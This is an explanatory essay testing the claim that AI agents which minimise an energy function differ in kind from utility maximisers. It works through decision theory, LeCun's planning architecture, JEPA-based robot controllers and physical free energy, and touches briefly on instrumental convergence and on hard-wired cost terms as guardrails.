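# Why minimising an energy function is not obviously different from maximising a utility

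## The claim that energy-minimising agents have no utility, and the terms needed to test it

An energy function assigns a number to every configuration a system might be in, low for configurations whose parts fit together or that someone wants and high for the rest. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name from physics for models that learn such a function from data, and several proposals for general-purpose AI agents now centre on an energy or a quantity named after one. A utility function, which decision theorists use to describe what an agent wants, assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI takes a utility-maximising agent as its model case, so it matters whether an agent that minimises an energy is a different kind of agent.

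Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes on intelligence, agency and AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), holds that minimising an energy function is different in kind from maximising a utility. He made the claim in a comment on a post of 17 November 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The post's author had argued that humans value rewards they generate internally, as in curiosity and play, at least as much as rewards from outside, and that an AI system which began to do the same might be showing signs of general intelligence. Leventov objected that agents of any capability can have this sort of motivation. The author then restated the question as whether anyone can design an AI that does not try to maximise some utility or minimise some cost. The author had no answer and wondered whether such an AI would be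 a computer cluster running for no purpose.

Leventov wrote that one can build an AI that will neither maximise nor minimise any utility or cost, "but only some form of energy". He offered active inference, GFlowNets, Yann LeCun's architecture and ReduNet as four such designs. He anticipated the objection that this merely replaced the word "utility" with "energy", and insisted that there was "a deep philosophical departure".

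Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. An active inference agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and revises its beliefs to lower a quantity called variational free energy. It ranks its plans by a related score, expected free energy, which accounts for both the agent's preferred outcomes and the information a plan would provide. A GFlowNet (generative flow network), a type of model that researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal have developed since 2021, is a neural network that learns to build objects step by step, producing each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the building block of LeCun's design, in which a learned model predicts the results of the agent's actions and the agent looks for actions whose predicted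 results score low on a cost function.

### How much argument stands behind the claim

Leventov said he did not know of any piece devoted to the departure he had in mind. He recommended the passages on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by numerical reward) in *Active Inference*, the 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston; the section "Reward is not enough" in LeCun's paper; and Yoshua Bengio's tutorial on GFlowNets. A reader therefore has to piece together an argument for the claim from designs that differ a good deal from each other.

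LeCun's paper is an awkward citation for the claim that energy-minimising agents have no utility. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* reproduces the paper's description of a component called the Intrinsic Cost module. The module does not learn. It takes in the present state of the world, or a state that the agent predicts, and returns a single number called the "intrinsic energy". This number measures the agent's momentary discomfort, and is high for pain and low or negative for pleasure. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost down over the long run, and the comment Leventov was replying to had quoted the sentence that says so. In at least one of the four designs, then, "energy" and "cost" are names for the same number, which LeCun says the agent minimises.

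LeCun's objection to reinforcement learning also does little to show that energy-minimising agents have no utility. In slides for a 2022 colloquium, LeCun (2022) says that an occasional reward gives a learner a few bits of information for some samples, while predicting future video frames gives it millions of bits for each sample. That is a good reason to learn about the world from prediction and give reward a smaller part in training, but it has no bearing on whether the trained agent is trying to minimise something. In the same slides, LeCun puts a second, trainable cost next to the fixed one and equates the trainable cost with the "critic" of reinforcement learning, the part of an agent that estimates how well things will go from here.

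The claim is better supported for active inference agents. Elsewhere on LessWrong, Leventov described these agents as having no explicit utilities. Instead, they have stronger or weaker beliefs about the world and about what sort of creature they are, and they act to make those beliefs come true. On this account, a robot that "wants" to reach the depot by noon is one that expects to be there by noon and moves until the expectation is correct. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding the DishBrain experiment?*, stated the idea more precisely by defining a goal as a probability distribution over future observations. On this formulation, the agent plans and acts to minimise an expected free energy that takes this distribution as one of its inputs.

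Someone in that discussion asked why the goal should not simply be a utility function, since the distribution looked like a reshuffling of terms. The respondent answered that a utility function must apply to something, and an agent can apply it only to its observations, and that real agents' goals are almost never sharp, so a probability distribution describes them better than a single target. Neither argument looks decisive. A utility function can take observations as its outcomes, and it need not be sharp, since it can grade many outcomes as finely as one likes. The respondent also granted that expected utility can be recovered from active inference by using the logarithm of an observation's probability as its utility.

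Leventov narrowed the claim in two ways. He contrasted his designs only with what he called "pure" reinforcement learning, which lacks entropy regularisation, an extra term that rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied. Many working systems include such a term. He also conceded that his claim was about what kind of agents these are and did not imply that they are safe. His four designs would still show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources, and the result could be as bad for humans as the textbook utility maximiser. He referred anyone who wanted an agent without that tendency to a separate literature on "mild optimisation", which deals with agents that do not push their objective to the limit.

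### Utility and cost

The definitions needed to test the claim are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a delivery robot has four routes to an address. The first is quick and disturbs nobody, the second is nearly as good, the third is slow, and the fourth ends at a locked gate. The robot's designers give the routes utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| Route | Utility | Energy | Twice the utility, plus 3 | Utility squared |
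|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −10 | 23 | 100 |
| Second | 9 | −9 | 21 | 81 |
| Third | 5 | −5 | 13 | 25 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A utility function is this kind of list, with a number for each outcome and higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. A cost is a number the agent tries to make small, so the negative of a utility can serve as a cost. A maximiser is a system that picks the option with the highest score, and a minimiser picks the one with the lowest. If the robot is a maximiser, it takes the first route every day, even if that route scores only slightly higher than the second. The energies in the table are the utilities with the sign reversed.

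Most choices involve chance, and then a maximiser needs the expected utility of each action a, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes x, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x)

Suppose the robot can also take a shortcut that has a 50% chance of being as good as the first route and a 50% chance of being as bad as the fourth. The shortcut's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as that of the slow but certain third route.

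In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard explanation of why an agent would average utilities and where the numbers come from. They considered an agent choosing among gambles whose preferences meet four conditions. First, it can compare any two gambles. Second, its preferences never run in a circle. Third, if it prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third is as good to it as the second. Fourth, if it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third gamble. They proved that any agent who meets these conditions chooses as though it had a utility function and preferred whichever gamble had the higher expected utility.

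The utilities are unique up to a positive scale and an added constant. Doubling every number in the example and adding 3 changes no choice. The shortcut then averages ½ × 23 + ½ × 3 = 13, still level with the third route. Squaring the numbers keeps the four routes in the same order, but the shortcut then averages 50 against 25 for the third route, so the robot now prefers the gamble. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are therefore meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

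The theorem concerns an agent's choices and does not require the agent to store or compute a utility. This somewhat weakens Leventov's remark that active inference agents have no explicit utilities, because an agent without an explicit utility still has one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense if its choices among gambles meet the four conditions. Engineers often use "utility" to mean a number that somebody wrote into the program or trained a network to output. A system may have a utility in one sense but not the other, and part of the disagreement on LessWrong comes from switching between the two senses.

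### Distributions, entropy and KL divergence

The designs on the list use probabilities as well as scores. A probability distribution over the four routes gives each route a non-negative number, and the four numbers add up to one. The maximiser always takes the first route, so its distribution is (1, 0, 0, 0). A robot that tossed a fair coin to choose between the first two routes would have (½, ½, 0, 0), and one that ignored the scores might have (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

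Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where an option with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms the maximiser's entropy is 0, since nobody watching it could be in any doubt about the next route. The coin-tosser's is log 2, or about 0.69, and the indifferent robot's is log 4, or about 1.39, which is the most that four options allow.

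The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. From the coin-tosser to the indifferent robot it is again log 2, because the coin-tosser is twice as likely as the robot to take each of the two routes it uses. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the robot sometimes takes the third and fourth routes, which the coin-tosser never takes. KL divergence therefore depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

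These two quantities let us define success as matching a whole distribution of behaviour rather than getting the highest score. A system succeeds when its KL divergence from the target distribution is zero, as a perfect GFlowNet's is. If the target gives the second route a sizeable share of the trips, a network that always took the first would fail, even though the first route has the highest score.

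### The score and the rule that uses it

To produce behaviour, the table needs a decision rule, a procedure that takes the scores and returns either a choice or a set of odds from which to draw one. The maximiser's rule is "take the highest", which is so familiar that people often treat it as part of what a utility function is. Other rules can use the same scores. The robot could check the routes in the order its map shows them and stop at the first one that scores 8 or more, so it would take the second route whenever the map showed that one first. It could keep to yesterday's route unless a neighbouring street scores better. Or it could choose at random, with better odds for better routes. All of these robots have the same utilities, but only the maximiser is sure to take the first route every time.

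Someone who sees only the behaviour may be unable to tell the score and the rule apart. A robot that arrives by the second route might be a strict maximiser with an unusual ranking, or it might have the ranking in the table and an easygoing rule. Jeff Beck, who has published on the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, raises the same ambiguity in *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong page that collects his contributions. He says that when agents see only part of the state of the world, free-energy agents and reinforcement-learning agents can each be mapped onto the other by a suitable choice of reward function and inference algorithm. That counts against any deep difference in what the two kinds of agent can do. But only the reward function is a score, while the inference algorithm is part of how the agent gets from scores to actions. If both have to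 be changed to make two agents match, it remains open whether the agents had the same preferences.

The claim that a system "does not maximise a utility" can mean two different things. It can be a claim about the score, that no number in the system represents its goal, or a claim about the rule, that the system has such a number but does something other than maximise it. Leventov's sentence covers both, and his examples differ in which one applies. A GFlowNet has an explicit reward and samples objects in proportion to it, so any departure from maximising a utility is in the rule. In active inference, the unusual part is the score, which contains a distribution over observations and a term for information. LeCun's agent, by his own description, has a cost and tries to make it small, and it is hard to see a departure of either kind.

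For each design, we therefore need to know what "energy" refers to and what the system does with its value. The term can refer to a quantity in physics, a way of writing down probabilities, a score for the agent's beliefs, or a measure of what the agent wants.

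## The sign-flip objection: a minimiser of E is a maximiser of −E

Leventov expected readers to reply that he had only exchanged one word for another. Written out in full, the reply is a short argument:

1. The agent picks the option with the lowest energy, E.
2. The option with the lowest E is the option with the highest −E.
3. An agent that ranks options by −E and picks the highest is a maximiser of −E, so −E is its utility function.
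4. Calling the function an energy therefore changes none of the agent's choices.

A delivery robot can take four routes, with energies of −10, −9, −5 and 0. If it minimises energy, it takes the first route, which has the lowest energy. Reversing the signs gives utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0, and a robot that maximises utility also takes the first route. If roadworks close that route, both robots take the second. The two robots behave identically, and their programs differ only by a minus sign.

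### What a change of sign does

Any option that minimises E also maximises −E. If x* has the lowest energy, then E(x*) ≤ E(x) for every option x. Multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality, so −E(x*) ≥ −E(x) for every x. This is true of any function, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. It is also true of gambles, because the average of −E is minus the average of E, so the robot's risky shortcut still ranks equal to the third route.

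The same substitution works for decision rules that do not look for the best option. A robot that takes the first route it finds with an energy of −8 or less behaves just like one that takes the first route it finds with a utility of 8 or more. If a robot picks its route at random, with odds that fall as energy rises, we can also describe the odds as rising with utility. So a design may well not be a maximiser, but that would be because of its decision rule, not because its score is called an energy.

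People who work with energy-based models treat the sign as a convention. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial that describes most of machine learning in terms of energies, Dai and Du (2026) write that in planning, costs and constraints contribute terms to the energy, "while rewards enter with the opposite sign". If a trip burns 3 units of fuel and earns a reward of 7 for punctuality, its energy is 3 − 7 = −4. Dai and Du, who have no stake in the dispute over utilities, also distinguish the energy, which is a score, from the procedure that samples from it or optimises it, which is a decision rule.

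### Does the agent pick the lowest energy, and the lowest energy of what?

The argument's first premise is that the agent picks the lowest-energy option, which is true of some systems and not others. The argument fails for a robot that picks its route at random or takes the first acceptable one it finds, because the premise is false of that robot.

In a milder and very common failure, a planner with billions of possible plans seldom finds the very best one and acts on the best it has found. Most people would still call it a maximiser, just as economists call a shopper one. That description is an idealisation, and its accuracy depends on how well the planner searches.

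The claim that −E is then the agent's utility function needs more care, because it can be true in a trivial sense. Any behaviour maximises some function, namely the one that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. We learn nothing about a falling stone by saying that it maximises a function of this kind.

−E is a utility in a sense that helps predict the agent only if it assigns numbers to outcomes. Suppose one robot has a low energy for reaching the address and another has a low energy for turning left at the first corner. On an ordinary day, both turn left and arrive. When roadworks block the left turn, the first robot takes another route, while the second drives up to the barrier. Both minimise an energy, but only the first behaves like the utility maximiser in the literature on AI risk, which keeps finding new means to the same end.

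When outcomes depend on chance, the agent must also rank its options by their average energy. An agent that ranks them by some other summary of the possible outcomes, such as the worst case, may not fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and flipping the sign of the energy doesn't change that.

### LeCun's agent

Of Leventov's four examples, LeCun's design fits the argument best. LeCun (2022) proposed it in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, as a plan for a machine that nobody had yet built. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of imagined actions. A cost module assigns an energy to each state, real or imagined. An actor proposes and revises the sequences of actions. A short-term memory stores the states and their energies, and a configurator sets up the other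 modules for the task at hand.

The energy of a state s is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a trainable cost:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost is the fixed measure of discomfort that the previous section described. The trainable cost comes from the critic. It retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic energy that the agent met some time later, and learns to predict the later energy from the earlier state. After enough training, it can identify states that are comfortable now but tend to lead to discomfort later.

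To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states s[1], s[2] and so on up to s[T], and the cost module adds up their energies:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total and repeats this until it settles. Suppose a walking robot is low on charge. It could cross a wet floor to the charger, with predicted energies of 2, 9 and 1, or go round by the wall, with energies of 2, 3 and 3. The totals are 12 and 8, so it takes the second route. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then looks again and replans. LeCun points out that this is essentially model-predictive control, a standard method in control engineering, except that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost.

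LeCun writes that the agent's goal is to "minimize the intrinsic cost over the long run". The energies belong to states of the world, so they are numbers for outcomes, and the actor searches for the plan with the lowest total. Both claims that could have failed therefore hold here, at least when the agent is planning, and −C serves as a utility function. LeCun reverses the sign himself in the passage headed "Reward is not enough", which Leventov recommended, where he describes a cost as "a negative reward" in a parenthesis.

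Minimising energy doesn't match maximising utility perfectly, partly because of how an agent might handle uncertainty. LeCun wants a world model that can predict several possible futures for the same plan. The agent would then minimise the average cost over those futures or, to avoid risk, some combination of the average and the variance (the average squared distance from the average). Minimising the average cost is the same as maximising expected utility, but minimising a combination that includes the variance is not.

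The delivery robot's shortcut shows why. Its energy is equally likely to be −10 or 0, so its average is −5 and its variance is 25. An agent that minimises the sum of average and variance gives the shortcut a score of 20. It gives the locked gate, whose energy is certain to be 0, a score of 0. The agent therefore drives to the locked gate, even though the shortcut is never worse than the gate and half the time is as good as the best route. An agent that prefers the best route to the gate, and that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing gambles, would never do this. LeCun's risk-averse agent may therefore lack a utility function in their sense. But an agent that maximised average utility minus the variance of utility would also drive to the gate.

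The configurator causes a different difficulty. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives, and the configurator sets the weights, so each drive is immutable but the mixture can change. Suppose the configurator gives more weight to speed on Monday and to quiet on Tuesday. The agent would then give something up on Monday to exchange a quiet route for a fast one, and give something up again on Tuesday to change back. Because its preferences reverse, no single utility function over routes fits both days.

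How much this matters depends on why the weights change. If the configurator changes them to lower the intrinsic cost over the long run, the agent is pursuing one subgoal at a time and its underlying goal stays the same. If they change for other reasons, the goal itself changes over time. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals, but he advises against elaborate modulation of the intrinsic cost because it could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

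### Why LeCun thinks the design differs from reward-driven learning

LeCun has real reasons for believing that his agent differs a good deal from one trained by reinforcement learning, but none of them concerns whether the agent minimises E or maximises −E.

LeCun's main technical reason is that the cost is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change its energy and adjust its plan accordingly. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment and the agent does not have the function that produces it. It has to try actions, observe the rewards, and estimate from many trials which changes would help. This difference is in the information the agent has about its score, and an agent could equally well have the formula for a utility, whose slope is the slope of the energy with the sign reversed. LeCun says that his proposal resembles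 optimal control more than reinforcement learning, but engineers in optimal control have always minimised costs without supposing that this gave their controllers a different kind of goal.

LeCun also argues that an agent with a world model needs far fewer trials. A self-driving car trained by rewards alone might have to leave the road thousands of times before it learned to slow down for a bend. One that could predict the skid would slow down without having crashed. Like his point about how little information rewards carry, this concerns learning, and it brings the agent closer to the textbook maximiser. Reinforcement learning without a world model typically produces a policy, a network that maps situations straight to actions and may never represent an outcome at all. LeCun's agent predicts the outcomes of its options, scores them and takes the best it can find. Anyone who wanted an example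 of an AI system that is not a utility maximiser would do better with the policy network. (LeCun's agent can also train such a network to imitate its own plans, for use when there is no time to deliberate.)

LeCun's last reason is about safety. He wants the intrinsic cost hard-wired to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting in bad directions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what this cost would register. This reason concerns who writes the function and whether training can change it, and designers can hard-wire a utility function too.

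A hard-wired term in a sum is also a weaker barrier than the word "guardrail" suggests, because other terms can outweigh it. Suppose the designers add 8 to the energy of any route that crosses a playground, and the first route does. Its energy rises from −10 to −2, and the robot takes the second route at −9. If the second and third routes are closed, the robot has to choose between the playground at −2 and the locked gate at 0, and it drives through the playground. The designers can raise the penalty, but then they have to guess in advance how large a penalty the other terms could ever outweigh. Designers of utility functions have exactly the same problem. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues more broadly that the architecture could lead to controllable and kind AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred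 on the Intrinsic Cost module.

### Robots that minimise the distance to a picture

Researchers at Meta, including LeCun, have since built a robot controller on part of this plan (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the hidden parts of a clip. The network predicts features, lists of numbers that summarise an image, rather than pixels, so it can ignore details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how a given movement would change the features. These videos had no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

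To give the arm a task, someone shows it a photograph of the finished result. The system converts the photograph into features z_g and the present camera view into features z. For a candidate sequence of movements a, the predictor P works out the features the camera would see at the end, and the energy of the sequence is the distance between that prediction and the goal:

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

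Here s is the current position of the arm and gripper, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. If the prediction were (2, 5) and the goal (3, 3), the energy would be 1 + 2 = 3. The planner searches for the movements with the lowest energy by drawing several hundred candidates at random, keeping the best, drawing new ones close to those, and repeating. The arm makes the first movement, then the system takes a new picture and plans again.

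Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory and compared the system with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
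| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each task had only twenty trials, and the researchers gave the system some help. For picking up and placing, they supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the planner switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

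Assran and colleagues stress that the arm managed all this without any task-specific reward. That is true of the training, but to choose a movement, the system computes E(a), the distance between the predicted result and the photograph, and looks for the movement that makes it smallest. If we called −E(a) the reward for ending up close to the photograph, the arm would move in the same way. The same distance formula is used in training, where it measures how far a prediction fell from what the camera later recorded. A goal is involved only in planning, where the formula measures how far a predicted future is from one that somebody asked for.

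The energy is also only as reliable as the predictions used to compute it. In a plot of the energy for a simple reaching task, the lowest point lay in the right direction but at a movement only about half as long as the correct one. The arm still reached the target because it planned again after every step. It minimises the distance between two sets of features, which is a stand-in for what the person with the photograph wants.

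Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the same kind of energy and enlarged the predictor to as many as 8 billion parameters, from about 300 million in V-JEPA 2-AC. They trained it on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and gave it only a photograph of the final state. On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting an object and 27% at picking up and placing. The 4-billion-parameter model's rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. They also ran π0.5, which takes its instructions as text. It did better at picking up and placing (53%) but worse at grasping (5%) and lifting (0%). They caution that the two kinds of model differ too much in training and instructions for a direct comparison.

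Zholus and colleagues scored several of their simulated tasks by the simulator's reward. Models trained with more computation predicted the future more accurately, and planners that used them to minimise the distance to the goal collected more reward. In one task, a kitchen appliance stood between the arm and its target. With small models, of fewer than 300 million parameters, the arm stayed stuck behind the appliance, but with larger ones it went round. The form of the energy was the same for every model, and better prediction made the system better at maximising a reward that appears nowhere in its program.

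These robots depart from expected utility in one respect. LeCun's proposal calls for a world model that offers several futures, but RoboJEPA's predictor gives a single guess. Zholus and colleagues train it to minimise the sum of the absolute errors, for which the best single guess is the median of the possible results. Suppose one push brings a cup exactly to its target six times in ten and knocks it over the other four, leaving it 10 units from the goal. A second push always leaves the cup 1 unit short. The average energies are 4 and 1, so an agent that minimised expected energy would choose the second push. A predictor that returns the median would predict that the first push lands the cup on the target, with an energy of 0, so the planner would choose that one. A planner that maximised reward with the same predictor would make the same choice.

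## Physical energy, and what physical systems do and do not minimise

Engineers chose the energy functions of the delivery robot and the robot arm to suit a task, but physical energy is a property that things have regardless of what anyone wants from them. Its unit is the joule, which is about the energy needed to lift a 100-gram apple by a metre. If the apple falls, its gravitational energy turns into energy of motion, and then into heat and a little sound when it lands. The energy changes form, but the total stays the same. An isolated system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings, cannot minimise its total energy because that total cannot change.

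A ball released at the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, where its gravitational energy is lowest, because friction transfers energy to the bowl and the air, whose molecules then move slightly faster. The surroundings gain as much energy as the ball loses, so the total is unchanged. Without friction, the ball would keep rolling back up to the height it started from for ever. The molecules practically never return the energy to the ball, because there are vastly more ways to spread it among them than to keep it all in the ball's motion. This is an instance of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

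People who believe that nature minimises something often cite the principle of least action. The action of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the time the movement takes. A body moving between two points in a given time takes a path whose action is stationary, which means that a very slight change to the path makes almost no difference to the action. A stationary point can be a minimum, like the bottom of a valley, or a saddle point, like the middle of a mountain pass, which is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another. According to *A Concerted Variational Strategy for Investigating Rare Events*, the action is at a true minimum only for short enough movements, is never at a maximum, and is most often at a saddle point. *The Least-Action Principle* uses the example of a ball rolling freely over a sphere, where the action depends on the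 length of the path. The ball follows a great circle, which is the shortest route until the ball reaches the point opposite its start. Beyond that point, the ball continues along the same circle even though going round the other way would be shorter.

### Free energy and the Boltzmann distribution

Many physical systems are in contact with surroundings so large that their temperature hardly changes, which physicists call a heat bath. When such a system keeps a fixed volume, the quantity that falls as it settles is its Helmholtz free energy:

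F = U − TS

Here U is the system's average energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy. If we measure temperature in units of energy, S is the entropy H from the first section, and room temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

F falls because of the second law. When the system gives heat to the bath, the bath's entropy rises by that heat divided by T. Adding the change in the system's own entropy gives a total change of −ΔF/T, where ΔF is the change in F. The combined entropy therefore rises exactly when F falls, so a physicist can describe the same process as minimising F or maximising the combined entropy.

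The bath keeps jostling the system, so the system settles into a probability distribution over configurations and not into a single one. For a distribution p, the free energy is

F(p) = Σ p(x) E(x) + T Σ p(x) log p(x)

To find the p that makes this smallest, define a second distribution b by

b(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x)/T)

Taking logarithms gives E(x) = −T log b(x) − T log Z. Substituting this into F(p) gives

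F(p) = T · KL(p ‖ b) − T log Z

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p and b are the same, so b has the lowest free energy. It is called the Boltzmann distribution, and Z is its partition function. Dai and Du reach the same exponential form by looking for the distribution with the highest entropy among those that share a given average. When that average is the energy, temperature is the rate at which energy can be traded for entropy.

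The delivery robot's four routes had energies of −10, −9, −5 and 0. For a physical system with four configurations at those energies, the probabilities would be:

| Temperature | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| T = 5 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Even at the lower temperature, the system would be in its second-best configuration more than a quarter of the time. We can compare its free energy with that of a system that always stays in the first configuration and of one that visits all four equally:

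| Distribution | Average energy | Entropy | F at T = 1 | F at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| All four equally | −6 | 1.39 | −7.39 | −12.93 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | −9.71 | 0.61 | −10.32 | −12.76 |
| Boltzmann, T = 5 | −8.27 | 1.19 | −9.46 | −14.21 |

Always staying in the first configuration gives the lowest average energy but not the lowest free energy at either temperature. At T = 5 it does worse than ignoring the energies altogether. So a system in a heat bath does not minimise its energy either, except in the limit as the temperature goes to zero. (The variational free energy of active inference has a similar formula, but it is a score for beliefs and has no units of joules.)

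### Does an energy-minimising AI only do what nature does?

Not everything in nature minimises energy, though many things end up in low-energy states if they can give off heat. This does not show that an AI which minimises energy is only doing what nature does and so can hardly be pursuing anything. The energy of a physical system is a quantity measured in joules, while the "energy" the AI minimises is a score defined by an engineer.

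The ball in the bowl fits the better version, and so does a soap film, whose energy is proportional to its area. The film on a wire loop shrinks until no small change would make it smaller, giving off a little heat as it shrinks. We can predict how the ball and the film move from the forces at each moment, without asking what either is trying to achieve. A slow ball will stop in a small dent in the side of the bowl, even though the bottom is lower.

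Proteins are a more interesting case because a folded protein looks like the solution to a problem. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* gives the example of lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. Random thermal motion moves the chain of amino acids through different shapes until it crumples into its most stable one, which happens to grip the sugar molecule. Free energy explains how the chain reaches this shape, but not why the shape is useful for digesting milk. It is useful because natural selection favoured animals whose chains folded into a shape that worked.

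A chess computer obeys the same physics as the other three. It takes in electrical energy, gives off heat, and conserves the total. Suppose a programmer reverses one sign in the program, so that the computer looks for the moves that are worst for its own side. It uses about as much electricity as before, but it now plays to lose. The laws of physics are compatible with either aim, so we can't work out from them which one the computer has. We would have to look at the program or watch some games. The computer also doesn't settle into a low-energy state while it plays, because the mains supply keeps it away from equilibrium. If someone unplugs it, it will settle and stop playing.

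### Energy functions, electricity and simulated motion

The name "energy-based" also suggests to some readers that these models save electricity. Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, describe a machine that shows why the two are unrelated. One of its tasks is to find two numbers a and b with a given product c, and the energy is

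E = (ab − c)²

For c = 0.4891, the pair 0.67 and 0.73 has an energy of zero, and the pair 0.70 and 0.73 has an energy of about 0.0005. The machine is a field-programmable gate array, a digital chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. It calculates these energies by ordinary arithmetic and uses pseudorandom numbers to choose new values of a and b, making lower-energy values more likely. The chip uses no less electricity to produce an answer with zero energy than to produce any other number.

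Chao and colleagues report that in one test the chip found the exact factors about 33,000 times faster than the software they compared it with. This figure compares running times, not electricity use, and most of the speedup came from representing each unknown as one continuous variable instead of many binary variables. A specialised method that constructs candidate answers directly was faster at this task.

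Even if a physical process does the calculation, the energy function does not determine how much energy the machine uses. Calculations in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) show that a machine can do the same task in a range of thermodynamic regimes. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how far one can reduce error, time and wasted energy together. An operator could in principle reach these limits, but working out how would require knowing the final distribution, which is the answer the machine was supposed to find.

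A program can also explore an energy function by simulating motion that conserves total energy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard way of drawing samples in statistics, treats E(x) as the height of a landscape and simulates a ball rolling over it without friction. Suppose that E(x) = x²/2 and the ball is at x = 3, where E is 4.5. The program gives the ball a random push that adds 8 units of energy of motion. The total stays at 12.5 while the ball rolls, so E can rise as well as fall, and the ball can climb as far as x = 5, where E is 12.5. After a while the program records the position, discards the speed, and gives the ball a new random push. With a small correction for errors in the simulated motion, the recorded positions follow the Boltzmann distribution.

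### Hardware that embodies an energy function

In some machines, physical energy and the energy of a model coincide. Engineers build a device whose energy in joules depends on its configuration in the same way as the energy function of some problem, then let the device find or sample low-energy configurations. Quantum annealers work like this, using quantum effects to search for low-energy states. Chao and colleagues cite, for example, a processor made of highly excited atoms that found near-optimal answers to a puzzle with up to 289 points, where the aim was to choose as many points as possible without choosing two neighbours. Excited atoms that are close together have a high energy, so the choices that the puzzle forbids correspond to high-energy configurations.

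Thermodynamic computers use random thermal motion to compute. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a prototype from Normal Computing, a startup in New York. Its eight small, connected electrical circuits behave like weights joined by springs. At T = 1, a single spring of stiffness 4 jiggles with an average squared displacement of ¼, so measuring the jiggling gives the reciprocal of 4. In the network, the fluctuations give the inverse of the whole matrix of couplings, a calculation that is common in machine learning and engineering. But natural thermal noise was too weak to move the circuits. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had to add noise from a random-number generator, which itself used energy. The board's "temperature" was therefore a setting that was separate from the temperature of the room.

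Normal's later chip, CN101, uses digital processing, so it is less clear that any physical energy, measured in joules, corresponds to the model's energy. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), by ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, dates the chip to June 2025 and its first successful test to August 2025. According to ARIA, the company aims for a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency, but the agency published no performance figures and cautioned that nobody yet knows how far the approach will scale.

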